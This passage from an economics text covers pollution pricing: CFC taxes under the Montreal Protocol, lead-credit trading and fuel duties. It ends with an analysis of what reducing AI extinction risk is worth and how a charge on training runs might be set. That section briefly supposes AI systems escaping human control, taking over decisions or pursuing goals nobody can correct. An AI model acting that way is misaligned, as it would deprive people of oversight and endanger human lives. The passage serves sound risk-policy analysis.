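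Weitzman views climate limits as insurance, so analysts can also assess a limit by how much it reduces the probability of extreme outcomes, even if nobody can value those outcomes. In Weitzman's power law, a doubling of carbon dioxide has a 1 in 17 chance of causing more than 6°C of warming. If a limit on concentrations reduced warming by a third at every level of climate sensitivity, that chance would fall to about 1 in 57. Society could then decide whether the reduction was worth the cost of the limit without first estimating the harm at 6°C, but it would still need to know the probability, which also depends on the uncertain tail.

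Some economists have instead tried to include the insurance motive in a damage-based price. In *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2023) model a decision-maker who dislikes risk and learns only gradually how harmful warming is. Under their preferred assumptions, the best policy limits expected warming in 2100 to about 1.5°C, and it still keeps warming below 2°C under more pessimistic assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions. A damage-based analysis that accounts for risk can therefore agree with a target such as the Paris Agreement's, although the result depends heavily on the discount rate.

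In the model of Bauer and colleagues, however, the price starts high and declines, whereas the price that meets a fixed carbon budget starts low and rises with the interest rate. Under a fixed budget, a tonne emitted now counts the same as a tonne emitted in 20 years. In their model, early emissions cause earlier damage, and later spending cannot easily undo the warming. A government that adopts a budget as insurance may therefore need a higher initial price than the cheapest way of meeting that budget would require.

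## Taxes combined with phaseouts: ozone-depleting chemicals and leaded gasoline

Baumol and Oates wanted governments to choose a standard and then use a price to meet it cheaply. Governments have twice come close to doing this with a standard of almost zero. They phased out ozone-depleting chemicals from the late 1980s, and they removed lead from gasoline for cars over about half a century, ending in 2021. A phaseout is a cap that falls on a set schedule to zero or nearly zero. In both cases, prices helped reduce use before a ban completed the phaseout.

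### Production limits under the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners, formed the bubbles in plastic foam and cleaned circuit boards. Once released, they drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation, a cause of skin cancer and cataracts. CFCs stay in the air for a very long time, so they are the kind of pollutant that Oates and Baumol thought governments should simply ban.

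In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which sets falling limits on the production of ozone-depleting chemicals. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *What Fixing the Ozone Layer Can Teach Us About Carbon Import Fees* (2024), 46 countries signed at first and all 197 eventually joined. *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax* (Pasfield and Paeffgen, 2013) gives the schedule for CFCs. Rich countries froze production in 1989 at its 1986 level, cut it by 75 per cent by 1994 and stopped, with a few exceptions, by 1996. Developing countries froze production in 1999, cut it by half in 2005 and by 85 per cent in 2007, and stopped in 2010.

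Governments agreed to these controls in stages. In London in 1990, they extended the list from 8 chemicals to 20 and promised to end CFC production by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought that date forward to the end of 1995, according to Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, an article for the US Internal Revenue Service.

The Protocol limits the production of CFCs but not their use. The owner of CFCs made before the deadline can still sell them, and a repair shop can recycle the gas from an old refrigerator. This spared people from scrapping equipment that still worked, though it later made smuggled CFCs somewhat harder to detect.

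In the United States, EPA gave allowances to companies that had made or imported the chemicals in earlier years, and reduced the allowances on a fixed schedule. One company could transfer allowances to another, but it had to give up slightly more than it transferred, so every transfer reduced the total.

### A tax on top of the limits

Congress added an excise tax from January 1990. For each chemical,

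tax = base rate × ozone-depletion factor × pounds.

The factor is the amount of ozone a pound of the chemical destroys relative to a pound of CFC-11. It is 1 for CFC-12 (used in car air conditioners), 0.8 for CFC-113 (a cleaning solvent), and 10 for halon-1301 (used to put out fires in aircraft). Relative prices were therefore meant to follow relative harm, as under a Pigouvian tax. But Congress raised the base rate in 1992 to match a faster phaseout, so the rate was closer to a target-consistent price than to an estimate of marginal damage.

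| Year | Base tax per pound | US limit on CFC production, as a share of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | none | 100% |
| 1990 | $1.37 | 100% |
| 1991 | $1.37 | 85% |
| 1992 | $1.67 | 80% |
| 1993 | $3.35 | 75% |
| 1994 | $4.35 | 25% |
| 1995 | $5.35 | 25% |
| 1996 | $5.80 | 0, apart from exemptions |

The first rate was about twice what a pound of CFCs then cost, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, so the 1995 rate was nearly eight times that price. Under *26 USC 4681*, the base rate rises by 45 cents for every year after 1995, reaching $19.30 in 2026.

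A tax that rises on a known date gives dealers a reason to buy in December and sell in January. Congress prevented this by taxing stocks of the chemicals. Anyone other than the manufacturer or importer who held them on 1 January for sale or for use in manufacturing owed the difference between the old and new rates. A wholesaler with 10,000 pounds of CFC-12 at the start of 1993 owed $16,800. Manufacturers and importers paid no tax on stocks, but they gained nothing by delaying sales, because they paid the rate in force on the day of sale.

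The tax also covered imported goods. The Internal Revenue Service published a table of how much of each chemical went into making a product, based on the usual American method. A laptop counted as 0.0357 pounds of CFC-113, which came to about 10 cents of tax in 1993. A computer worth more than $100,000 counted as nearly 28 pounds, or about $74. Importers paid less if they could show that their supplier used less of the chemical, so a foreign factory had some reason to change its cleaning process even if its own government did not require it. Imported products brought in $80 million of the $757 million that the tax raised in 1993.

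Milne (2011), in *Environmental Taxation in the United States*, presents the tax as a model of how to tie a rate to the harm, but the tax had large exceptions. The formula would have set a rate of $33.50 a pound for halon-1301 in 1993, but Congress was phasing in the halon rates and the actual charge was 25 cents. Per unit of ozone damage, users of halon-1301 therefore paid less than a hundredth of what users of air conditioners paid.

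### Whether the tax or the cap did the work

Boroshok reports two views of the tax. One is that it raised prices enough to cut the use of CFCs below the legal limit. The other is that it worked as a windfall profits tax, because the limits would have made CFCs scarce and expensive anyway, so the tax only took the extra profit from producers. Either can be right, depending on how large the tax is compared with the price increase that the cap would cause on its own.

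Suppose CFCs cost $0.70 a pound to make. At that price buyers want 100 million pounds, and they want 10 million pounds less for every dollar the price rises. The government caps production at 60 million pounds, which pushes the price up to $4.70.

| Tax per pound | Price to buyers | Pounds sold | Producers' scarcity profit | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4.70 | 60 million | $240 million | $0 |
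| $3 | $4.70 | 60 million | $60 million | $180 million |
| $4 | $4.70 | 60 million | $0 | $240 million |
| $5 | $5.70 | 50 million | $0 | $250 million |

A tax of up to $4 does not help protect the ozone layer, because buyers pay the same price and use the same amount. The government just collects money that would have gone to the companies holding allowances. Above $4, the tax sets the price, production falls below the cap and the allowances become worthless. This combination is a cap with a price floor, one of the hybrids described earlier. An allowance has value only when the cap binds, so its market price would show which case applied in a given year.

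In 1989 there was a freeze but no tax. The tax analyst Andrew Hoerner concluded that, in the following years, the tax helped cut production well beyond what the Protocol and its London revision required. If so, the cap did not bind in at least some of those years.

Revenue figures also suggest that CFC production was well below the legal limit in 1993, even if it had been right at the limit in 1992. The base tax rate for most of the chemicals doubled in 1993. If sales had stayed the same, revenue would have doubled from $580 million to about $1.16 billion, but it rose only to $757 million. This implies that taxed sales fell by roughly a third, while the legal limit on CFCs fell only from 80 to 75 per cent of the 1986 level. The comparison is rough because the two revenue totals come from different sets of tax records and some uses were taxed at reduced rates.

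This was not due to the tax alone. In February 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would speed up its phaseout, and refrigerator manufacturers who knew that CFCs would soon be illegal had good reason to redesign their products regardless of the tax. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of the tax from that of the phaseout.

In 1994 the limit dropped by two thirds, from 75 to 25 per cent, while the tax rose by less than a third. The limit was then much more likely to bind, and the tax was more likely to work mainly as a way of collecting scarcity profits. From 1996 the ban determined how much anyone could produce. The tax still applied to manufacturers' remaining stocks, so a company could not produce a large quantity cheaply before the deadline and sell it untaxed afterwards.

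Rich countries went from a freeze to a near-complete stop in seven years, and according to the Climate Leadership Council, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. The tax also gives a rough idea of the cost. A firm that stopped using CFC-12 in 1993 to avoid the tax must have expected switching to cost less, per pound of CFC-12 avoided, than the gas's pre-tax price plus $3.35. A firm that kept buying presumably expected switching to cost more, at least that year. These limits don't measure the average cost of the phaseout.

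### Inhalers and smugglers

Some uses of ozone-depleting chemicals were worth continuing even at a high price. CFC-12 was the propellant in asthma inhalers, and Congress permanently fixed the tax for that use at $1.67 a pound. Governments also allowed some production for essential uses after the phaseout deadline, and EPA set out rules for it in the Federal Register (1995). The ban made such rules necessary because officials had to decide which users could continue. Under a tax alone, asthma patients would have paid the tax, while owners of old air conditioners would eventually have stopped buying the chemical.

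Smuggling was a larger problem. Developing countries could legally produce CFCs for years after rich ones had stopped, and could do so cheaply. Pasfield and Paeffgen write that in the mid-1990s CFCs were second only to cocaine among goods smuggled through the port of Miami. EPA checked the companies that held allowances but was largely unaware of importers that had none. The Customs Service knew who was importing CFCs but did not know about the phaseout. Smugglers brought in hundreds of thousands of pounds before the two agencies compared their information.

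The true amount may have been much larger. Milne cites a 1996 Miami case in which prosecutors charged four people in connection with $22 million in unpaid tax on CFC-12. At the 1995 rate, that is the tax on about 4 million pounds of the chemical.

Pasfield and Paeffgen argue that the tax made smuggling more profitable. In the example above, this is true only when the tax sets the price. A smuggler who buys CFCs abroad for $0.70 a pound and sells them in the United States for $4.70 makes $4 a pound whether or not the legal price includes a $3 tax. Once the ban had made CFCs scarce, removing the tax might have done little to discourage smugglers, and it would have cost the government revenue and prevented prosecutors from charging smugglers with tax evasion.

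### Lead limits and the trade in lead rights

Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s because it was the cheapest way to raise octane, which stops fuel from igniting too early in the engine. In the early 1970s President Nixon proposed a tax on lead additives, but Congress did not pass it. EPA used limits instead, partly to protect the catalytic converters that cleaned the exhaust of new cars from the 1975 model year. Lead ruins these converters, so gas stations had to offer unleaded gasoline from July 1974.

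Leaded gasoline contained about 3 grams of lead per gallon before the rules began. *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (Kerr and Newell, 2001) lists the limits that followed.

| From | Limit, in grams per gallon | Applies to the average of | Trading between refineries |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 | all gasoline | no |
| November 1982 | 1.1 | leaded gasoline | yes |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | leaded gasoline | yes, with banking |
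| January 1986 | 0.1 | leaded gasoline | yes, and refineries may use banked rights |
| January 1988 | 0.1 | leaded gasoline | no |
| January 1996 | ban for road vehicles | | |

Until October 1980, refineries that were quickly increasing their output of unleaded gasoline could use 0.8 grams instead of 0.5. Small refineries had looser limits until July 1983, in some cases as high as 2.65 grams.

The lead limit before 1982 was 0.5 grams per gallon averaged over all of a refinery's gasoline, while the new limit of 1.1 grams applied only to leaded gallons, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Under the older rule, a refinery whose output was half unleaded could put about 1 gram into each leaded gallon. If it raised the unleaded share to three quarters, it could put in 2 grams, and its total use of lead stayed the same. Under the new rule, total lead fell automatically as new cars replaced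 old ones and drivers bought less leaded gasoline.

Trading let refineries meet the lead limit on average. When the limit was 1.1 grams of lead per leaded gallon, a refinery that made 10 million leaded gallons with 0.8 grams each could sell the right to use 3 million grams. The buyer could then make 10 million gallons with 1.4 grams each. Refineries earned these rights by making leaded gasoline with less lead than the limit allowed, so the scheme did not cap the total amount of lead. It worked because sales of leaded gasoline were falling for another reason.

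During 1985, refineries could also bank rights for later use. A refinery that used 0.6 grams of lead per gallon early in the year, when the limit was 1.1, saved 0.5 grams on each gallon. In 1986, when the limit was 0.1, it could use that saving to make a gallon with 0.6 grams. The two gallons together contained as much lead as they would have without banking, but part of the cut came sooner. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, say that banking made the whole phasedown quicker, and estimate that the scheme saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar rules without trading or banking.

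Trading may have mattered even more for politics. Advocates had promoted emissions trading as a way to loosen regulation, but in this case it helped to tighten it. The Reagan administration had promised to reduce regulation of industry, and small refineries could not afford the equipment that strict limits would require. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the lead phasedown, argues that these refineries accepted a stricter standard because they could comply by buying credits. Refiners that had already invested in making unleaded fuel wanted their competitors to face the same limits.

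In February 1985, Joel Schwartz and colleagues at EPA published a cost-benefit analysis that supported the cut to 0.1 grams. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence*, they found that the benefits exceeded the costs by $700 million in 1985, mainly because people would spend less on medical care and car maintenance. This kind of evidence was missing for the condor. Part of the benefit was motorists' savings on repairs, which are far easier to estimate than the value of a species or even of a child's intelligence.

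### How refineries responded

Kerr and Newell studied 378 American refineries between 1971 and 1995 to find out what made them invest in isomerization, a process that raises octane without lead. They estimated a hazard rate, which here is the chance that a refinery without the equipment would install it in a given year. A small isomerization unit cost about $2.6 million in 1986.

When the lead regulations became 10 per cent more stringent, by a measure that combined the lead limit with the share of leaded gasoline, refineries became about 40 per cent more likely to invest in isomerization. Kerr and Newell conclude that the lead rules account for nearly all such investment over the period.

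Trading lead rights should shift investment to refineries that can cut lead cheaply and sell their spare rights, and Kerr and Newell found this pattern. They used records of 1983 trades to estimate how likely each refinery was to sell. The gap in investment between likely sellers and likely buyers was wider when refineries could trade than when each had to comply alone.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Only 63 refineries installed the equipment, and the rules changed for all of them at the same times. Kerr and Newell also group the trading years with the years before 1979, when refineries could use as much lead as they liked, so the comparison is not purely between trading and a uniform limit. But when they tried different dates for the change in behaviour, the model fitted best with the end of 1987, when trading stopped.

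By 1995 almost no leaded gasoline was sold in the United States, so the 1996 ban removed very little lead and mainly ensured that leaded gasoline would not return.

### Fuel duty in Europe and the end of leaded gasoline

From the mid-1980s, several European governments, including those of Germany, Sweden and Britain, taxed leaded petrol more heavily than unleaded. Suppose unleaded petrol costs 2 cents a litre more to refine. With equal taxes, drivers whose cars can run on either fuel save money by buying leaded. A duty 5 cents a litre higher on leaded petrol makes unleaded 3 cents cheaper, so these drivers switch without waiting to buy a new car.

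The American limits applied to refineries and left leaded gasoline cheaper than unleaded for drivers. To stop people from putting leaded fuel into cars with catalytic converters, EPA required carmakers and gas stations to use filler inlets and nozzles sized so that leaded nozzles would not fit those cars. A tax that makes leaded gasoline cost more than unleaded removes the financial incentive to use the wrong fuel.

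The duty's effect in Europe is hard to judge, because new cars there also came to need unleaded petrol for their catalytic converters. The duty could not guarantee an end to leaded petrol, because some older engines need a little lead to protect their valves, and their owners would have kept paying. Europe had banned leaded petrol by 2000, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. Algeria was the last country to ban it, in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*.

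### Why stopping at a little lead made little sense

Removing the last few units of lead appears to be worth the cost, unlike with many pollutants, whose last few units do little harm. Even small amounts of lead can lower a child's IQ, according to *Getting the Lead Out of Gasoline Around the Globe*, a report by the American campaign group NRDC. Research on lead in children's blood also suggests that each extra unit does more harm at low levels than at high ones. Marginal damage would then rise as exposure falls, which is the reverse of the usual assumption.

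This is another nonconvexity, and as on the polluted river, it can mislead a regulator who proceeds in small steps. Suppose three equal cuts in exposure cost $2 billion each and avoid $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion of harm, respectively. The first cut fails a cost-benefit test on its own, but all three together cost $6 billion and avoid $7 billion of harm.

Children also swallowed lead in dust from old paint and in water from lead pipes, so the last cut in gasoline lead did not end their exposure. The value of that cut depended on how much lead remained from these and other sources.

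### What the price added to the ban, and the ban to the price

While ozone-depleting chemicals and lead in gasoline were still legal, prices helped determine who stopped using them first. Because refineries could trade lead credits, EPA did not need to know which ones could raise octane cheaply without lead. The tax on ozone-depleting chemicals similarly let CFC users decide how soon to stop.

A price alone would have been unlikely to bring the quantity to zero, because it would have had to exceed what any user was willing to pay. Legislators rarely set environmental taxes that high. According to EPA's *The United States Experience with Economic Incentives for Protecting the Environment* (2001), most pollution fees are too low to have much effect.

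A tax without a phaseout can go out of date, as the American tax on cars with high fuel consumption did. Congress introduced it in 1978 and, as Milne points out, had not raised the rates since 1990 or ever changed the thresholds. An exemption for "non-passenger vehicles" came to cover sport utility vehicles, which few families drove when Congress wrote the law. The tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, by contrast, rises every year without a vote.

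A ban with a fixed date also matters to companies that make substitutes. A firm deciding whether to build a factory for a new refrigerant has to know that customers will need it. A tax makes that demand likely, but Congress can repeal the tax, and the old product may get cheaper. Congress can repeal a ban too, but the CFC deadline was part of a treaty, so the United States could not abandon it without breaking its commitment to other countries.

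### Four conditions, and what happened without them

In both phaseouts, users could find substitutes, a fairly small number of companies made the product, inspectors could measure it, and few people still had much use for it by the end. Nobody can observe how the phaseouts would have gone without these advantages, but in both cases some parts of the market lacked one of them.

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, many uses of CFCs had no proven alternative, and isomerization was a new process when EPA began to restrict lead. The limits and the tax gave companies a reason to develop and install substitutes. Some early replacements for CFCs were HCFCs, related chemicals that do less harm to ozone. The common ones destroy between 2 and 12 per cent as much ozone per pound as CFC-11. Congress did not tax them, and the United States did not plan to end their production until 2030. If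 governments had insisted in 1987 on substitutes that did no harm to ozone, the phaseout would probably have been much slower. Governments made exceptions where no good substitute appeared in time. Inhalers still used CFCs after 1996, and small piston-engined aircraft continued to burn leaded fuel for decades after the United States banned it for cars.

Governments could regulate a small number of producers instead of individual cars and refrigerators. In 1993, only 197 American businesses reported tax on ozone-depleting chemicals that they had sold or used as manufacturers or importers. About two thirds of the ozone tax came from the 20 companies that paid the most environmental excise tax of all kinds. There were a few hundred refineries and more than a hundred million cars. Smuggling gives some idea of what would have happened with thousands of small suppliers. Importers unknown to EPA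 evaded the limits for years, yet American use of CFCs still fell a long way. More producers would have made the phaseouts easier to evade and more expensive to enforce, but probably would not have stopped them.

Regulators could measure both pollutants. A laboratory can weigh the lead in a gallon of gasoline, and a pound of CFC-12 does the same damage whoever releases it. Officials could even tax imported electronics whose solvent had already evaporated, by assuming that typical amounts had been used. But tests could not distinguish recycled CFCs, which were legal after the deadline, from newly made ones, which were not, because the two are the same chemical. Pasfield and Paeffgen identify the trade in recycled CFCs as one route by which new CFCs from developing countries reached the black market. If inspectors had been unable to tell any legal CFCs from illegal ones, neither the tax nor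 the ban could have worked for long.

A near-zero limit costs little only if the last units are worth little to their users. For most drivers, lead was worth only the few cents a gallon that it saved the refiner. Halons were worth much more for fire protection in aircraft, and Congress charged only a token tax on them in the early years. The value of the last units depends heavily on whether a substitute is available. The last pound of CFC-12 in a car air conditioner is worth no more than the cost of switching to another refrigerant, but before inhalers had another propellant, the last pound of CFCs used in them could be worth a patient's life.

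## Putting a value on a small probability of AI catastrophe

The harm that people fear most from advanced artificial intelligence has never happened, unlike the damage from lead or CFCs. Some researchers think that AI systems could escape human control, or help someone make a biological weapon, and that humanity might not survive. Others consider this almost impossible. Economists have nevertheless begun to calculate how much reducing the risk would be worth, starting from the value of a statistical life.

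### How much to spend on safety

American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that, at this value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the United States produces per person in a year, which is about $85,000. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, though this was not necessarily the right amount.

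The right amount to spend on safety is less than people would pay to be rid of the risk, because spending removes only some of it. Jones takes it for granted that companies will develop AI, and assumes a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of T years. If society spends a share s of its output on safety in each of those years, the probability of extinction is

δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ks), where k = −T ln(1 − ξ).

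Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, and φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the share of the removable risk that spending a whole year's output would eliminate.

Society should keep spending until the last dollar is worth as much in lower risk as it would be in consumption. Jones shows that this happens when

s/(1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life.

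The elasticity is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption, about 180 for an average American. With a risk of 1 per cent and an elasticity of only 0.01, multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 per cent of output.

In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 per cent and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year, which by the formula lowers the risk to about 0.67 per cent.

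| Change to the main case | Best spending, as a share of yearly output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Value of life of $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, equal in number to today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model with 10 million random combinations of assumptions. The average answer was 8.1 per cent of output, but in a third of the runs the best amount was zero. Roughly speaking, society should spend nothing if

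ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1,

where willingness to pay is the value of the removable risk in years of output. In the main case this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If safety spending worked only a fifth as well, the product would be 0.6, and the best policy would change from spending about a sixth of output to spending nothing. The values of ξ in the simulations run evenly from 0 to 0.99. They are assumptions, and no history of safety research exists from which to estimate them.

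### How much risk to accept

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether society should build the most powerful kind of AI at all. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) They compare an economy that grows by 1.75 per cent a year with one in which AI systems take over the important decisions. In the second, either everyone dies at once or growth accelerates to as much as 40 per cent a year. They calculate the highest probability of extinction that a planner acting for everyone would accept.

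The answer depends mainly on the curvature of utility, θ, which is the same measure of risk aversion as η in Weitzman's model. Utility from consumption C is

u = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ).

If θ is above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. People who already live well then have little to gain from explosive growth and could lose almost everything. If θ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so a large enough increase in wealth can justify a large risk. At a discount rate of 3 per cent and growth of 30 per cent, a planner with a θ of 0.7 would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

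The results also depend on the level of consumption at which life is worth no more than death. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at that level, and their published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much. With θ at 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 times yearly consumption. Jones values the remaining life of someone with 40 years left at 180 times yearly consumption, which is 4.5 times yearly consumption for each year of life. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a year of life worth five times yearly consumption.

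| Curvature θ | Acceptable risk of extinction, as published | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth five years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 9% |

Growiec and Prettner regard 1.5 as realistic and conclude that society should build such an AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent. With a more typical value of life, the limit would be more than sixty times as high. More curvature still lowers the acceptable risk, but the very small published limits come largely from the choice of zero point.

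Their estimates of what society would pay for safety are less sensitive. With θ at 1, people would give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption forever to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. With the lower value of life, they would still give up 78 per cent. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because, at 30 per cent growth, consumption multiplies by eight in about seven years. For a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 per cent chance of extinction 50 years later, the published figure is 25 per cent.

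### From willingness to pay to a charge

Neither calculation produces a tax rate. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, but does not suggest a rate. Both papers value removing a whole risk, whereas a Pigouvian tax is based on the harm from one more unit of the activity. For AI, the unit might be a training run (the long computation that produces a new model), the release of a model, or a year of development. In the hazard-based carbon tax formula, the corresponding term was the marginal hazard multiplied by the loss.

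If the loss is 8 billion lives at $10 million each, the total is $80,000 trillion. The charge for one training run is that total multiplied by the probability of extinction that the run adds.

| Probability added by one run | Charge |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion |

A company might pay the lowest of these charges and carry on, but the highest would amount to a ban because no company could pay it.

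An estimate of the total risk does not determine which row applies. Suppose that AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction and that companies will carry out 100 large training runs. The average run accounts for a risk of 1 in 10,000. But if a competitor is about to train an equally dangerous model anyway, cancelling one run might barely reduce the total risk. A run that first gives AI some dangerous ability might account for most of the 1 per cent. Another run might reduce the total by producing a safer model that replaces a riskier one.

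A charge on a year of development raises a similar problem, because stopping for a year may only postpone the danger. If the risk is 1 per cent whenever the technology arrives, a year's delay gives everyone a 1 per cent chance of living one year longer. At $10 million for 40 years of life, a year is worth $250,000, so the delay is worth $2,500 a person, or $20 trillion in total. If researchers could use the year to eliminate the risk, the delay would be worth $800 trillion. Neither figure subtracts the benefits of AI that people would have to wait for.

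### What the value of a life assumes

The $10 million is an American figure, and people in poorer countries have less money to spend on reducing their risks. If average consumption worldwide is $10,000 a year and people everywhere value their lives at 180 times their yearly consumption, the average value of a life is $1.8 million. The charge for a probability of one in a million then falls from $80 billion to $14.4 billion. A uniform value avoids counting a rich person's death as a greater loss than a poor person's, but it no longer measures what people would pay.

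Multiplying a risk of death by $10 million is more reliable when the risk is small, because the figure comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. At this value, each person would pay $10 to avoid an added one-in-a-million risk, which is plausible, but would have to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk, and many people do not have that much.

Extinction may also be worse than the same number of separate deaths. Growiec and Prettner point out that when individuals take risks with their own lives, others survive and have children, so humanity continues. Extinction would leave no one to do this. Evidence from people who accept dangerous jobs for higher pay may therefore understate how much humanity should pay to avoid extinction.

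A larger question is whether to count people who have not been born. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, approaches it through the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between two views. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist lose nothing, so extinction is terrible only because of what it does to those alive. On the total view, what matters is the total amount of wellbeing, so extinction also destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed.

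Jones includes future people by multiplying their number, relative to today's population, by the value of a whole life and adding the result to the loss. A newborn can expect about twice as many years as the average person has left, so each future life counts about twice as much as a current one. One extra generation of 8 billion people therefore triples both the loss and the charge on a training run. The best level of safety spending rises proportionally less, from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of output, because each further dollar removes less of the risk.

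If the charge covers many generations, it depends on how much less a future life counts than a present one. Leigh notes that at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives in 500 years, which few people would accept. Suppose a new generation of 8 billion follows every 80 years without end, and each life counts double, as in Jones's model. The table shows the charge for a run that adds one in a million to the probability of extinction.

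| Yearly discount rate on future lives | Charge |
|---|---|
| Future people do not count | $80 billion |
| 1% | $211 billion |
| 0.1% | $2 trillion |
| 0.01% | $20 trillion |

If future lives are not discounted, the charge has no limit, so the infinite losses of the dismal theorem return even though each life has a finite value. Which discount rate is right for future lives is a moral question.

### A probability without a record

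Leigh notes that insurers can price house fires, which affect about 1 house in 300 each year. Insurers have no comparable record for AI training runs. If every run carried the same risk, it would take about 3 million runs without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below one in a million. A thousand safe runs would rule out, with the same confidence, only risks above about 0.3 per cent, and the charge for a 0.3 per cent risk would be $240 trillion. Even that limit on the risk is too optimistic, because each new generation of models can do things that earlier ones could not.

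Expert forecasts differ enormously. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the probability that AI destroys humanity, ranging from less than 0.01 per cent (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to more than 95 per cent (the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky). Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording.

These estimates are all of the total probability, and people who agree on the total can disagree about what would change it. Growiec and Prettner break it down into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and that, if they don't, they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. The total is about 19 per cent if all four are 50 per cent, but also if they are 100, 30, 30 and 50 per cent. Halving the chance that the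 goals conflict from the start would lower the total by 3.1 percentage points in the first case and 2.3 in the second. If a catastrophe is valued at $80,000 trillion, the difference between those two reductions is worth about $700 trillion. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four separate probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closest to estimating added probability. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered separately for slow and rapid progress in AI.

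| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points |

A tenth of humanity is 800 million people, worth $8,000 trillion at $10 million each. The extra risk by 2030 would therefore cost at least $74 trillion. But this is the cost of moving from one hypothetical scenario to another, and a tax would have to divide it among the models responsible for the difference. The scenarios may also differ in other ways, such as how strictly governments regulate. And the risk figures are medians, so the gap between them may not match the gap a typical expert would estimate.

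Surveys also define catastrophe differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 security specialists between April and July 2026, defining an AI catastrophe as one that kills at least 10 million people. Of these specialists, 40 per cent put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 5 per cent or more. One that killed 10 million people would cost $100 trillion, an 800th of the cost of extinction.

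### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers specialize in pricing risk, but many are avoiding this one. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they appear ready to exclude some or all uses of AI from business policies because they find the risks too broad and obscure to price. EconoFact reports that the largest AI companies are struggling to buy as much insurance as they want.

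Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, suggest building up estimates from detailed stories. One team writes a scenario that explains who does what, where and with which AI system. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The expected yearly loss from all the scenarios is

Σ λₖZₖ,

where λₖ is the yearly probability of scenario k and Zₖ is its cost. A scenario with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $200 billion adds $200 million a year. One with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a cost of $50 trillion adds $500 million. To calculate a tax, the underwriters would have to estimate each probability twice, with and without the new model.

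Counting only past events leaves out all these losses, so the method should bring the total closer to the truth, though it still omits disasters that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no real event to check the underwriters' figures against. They assume that errors in the figures average out to zero, so that the errors make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. The errors would not average out if the underwriters all relied on the same mistaken idea of what AI can do.

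The US Treasury already runs a version of this exercise for terrorism. Every year it describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them, as Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. All but small insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 per cent respond. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and his co-authors want a similar exercise for AI disasters, and argue that the discipline of underwriting would also calm exaggerated fears.

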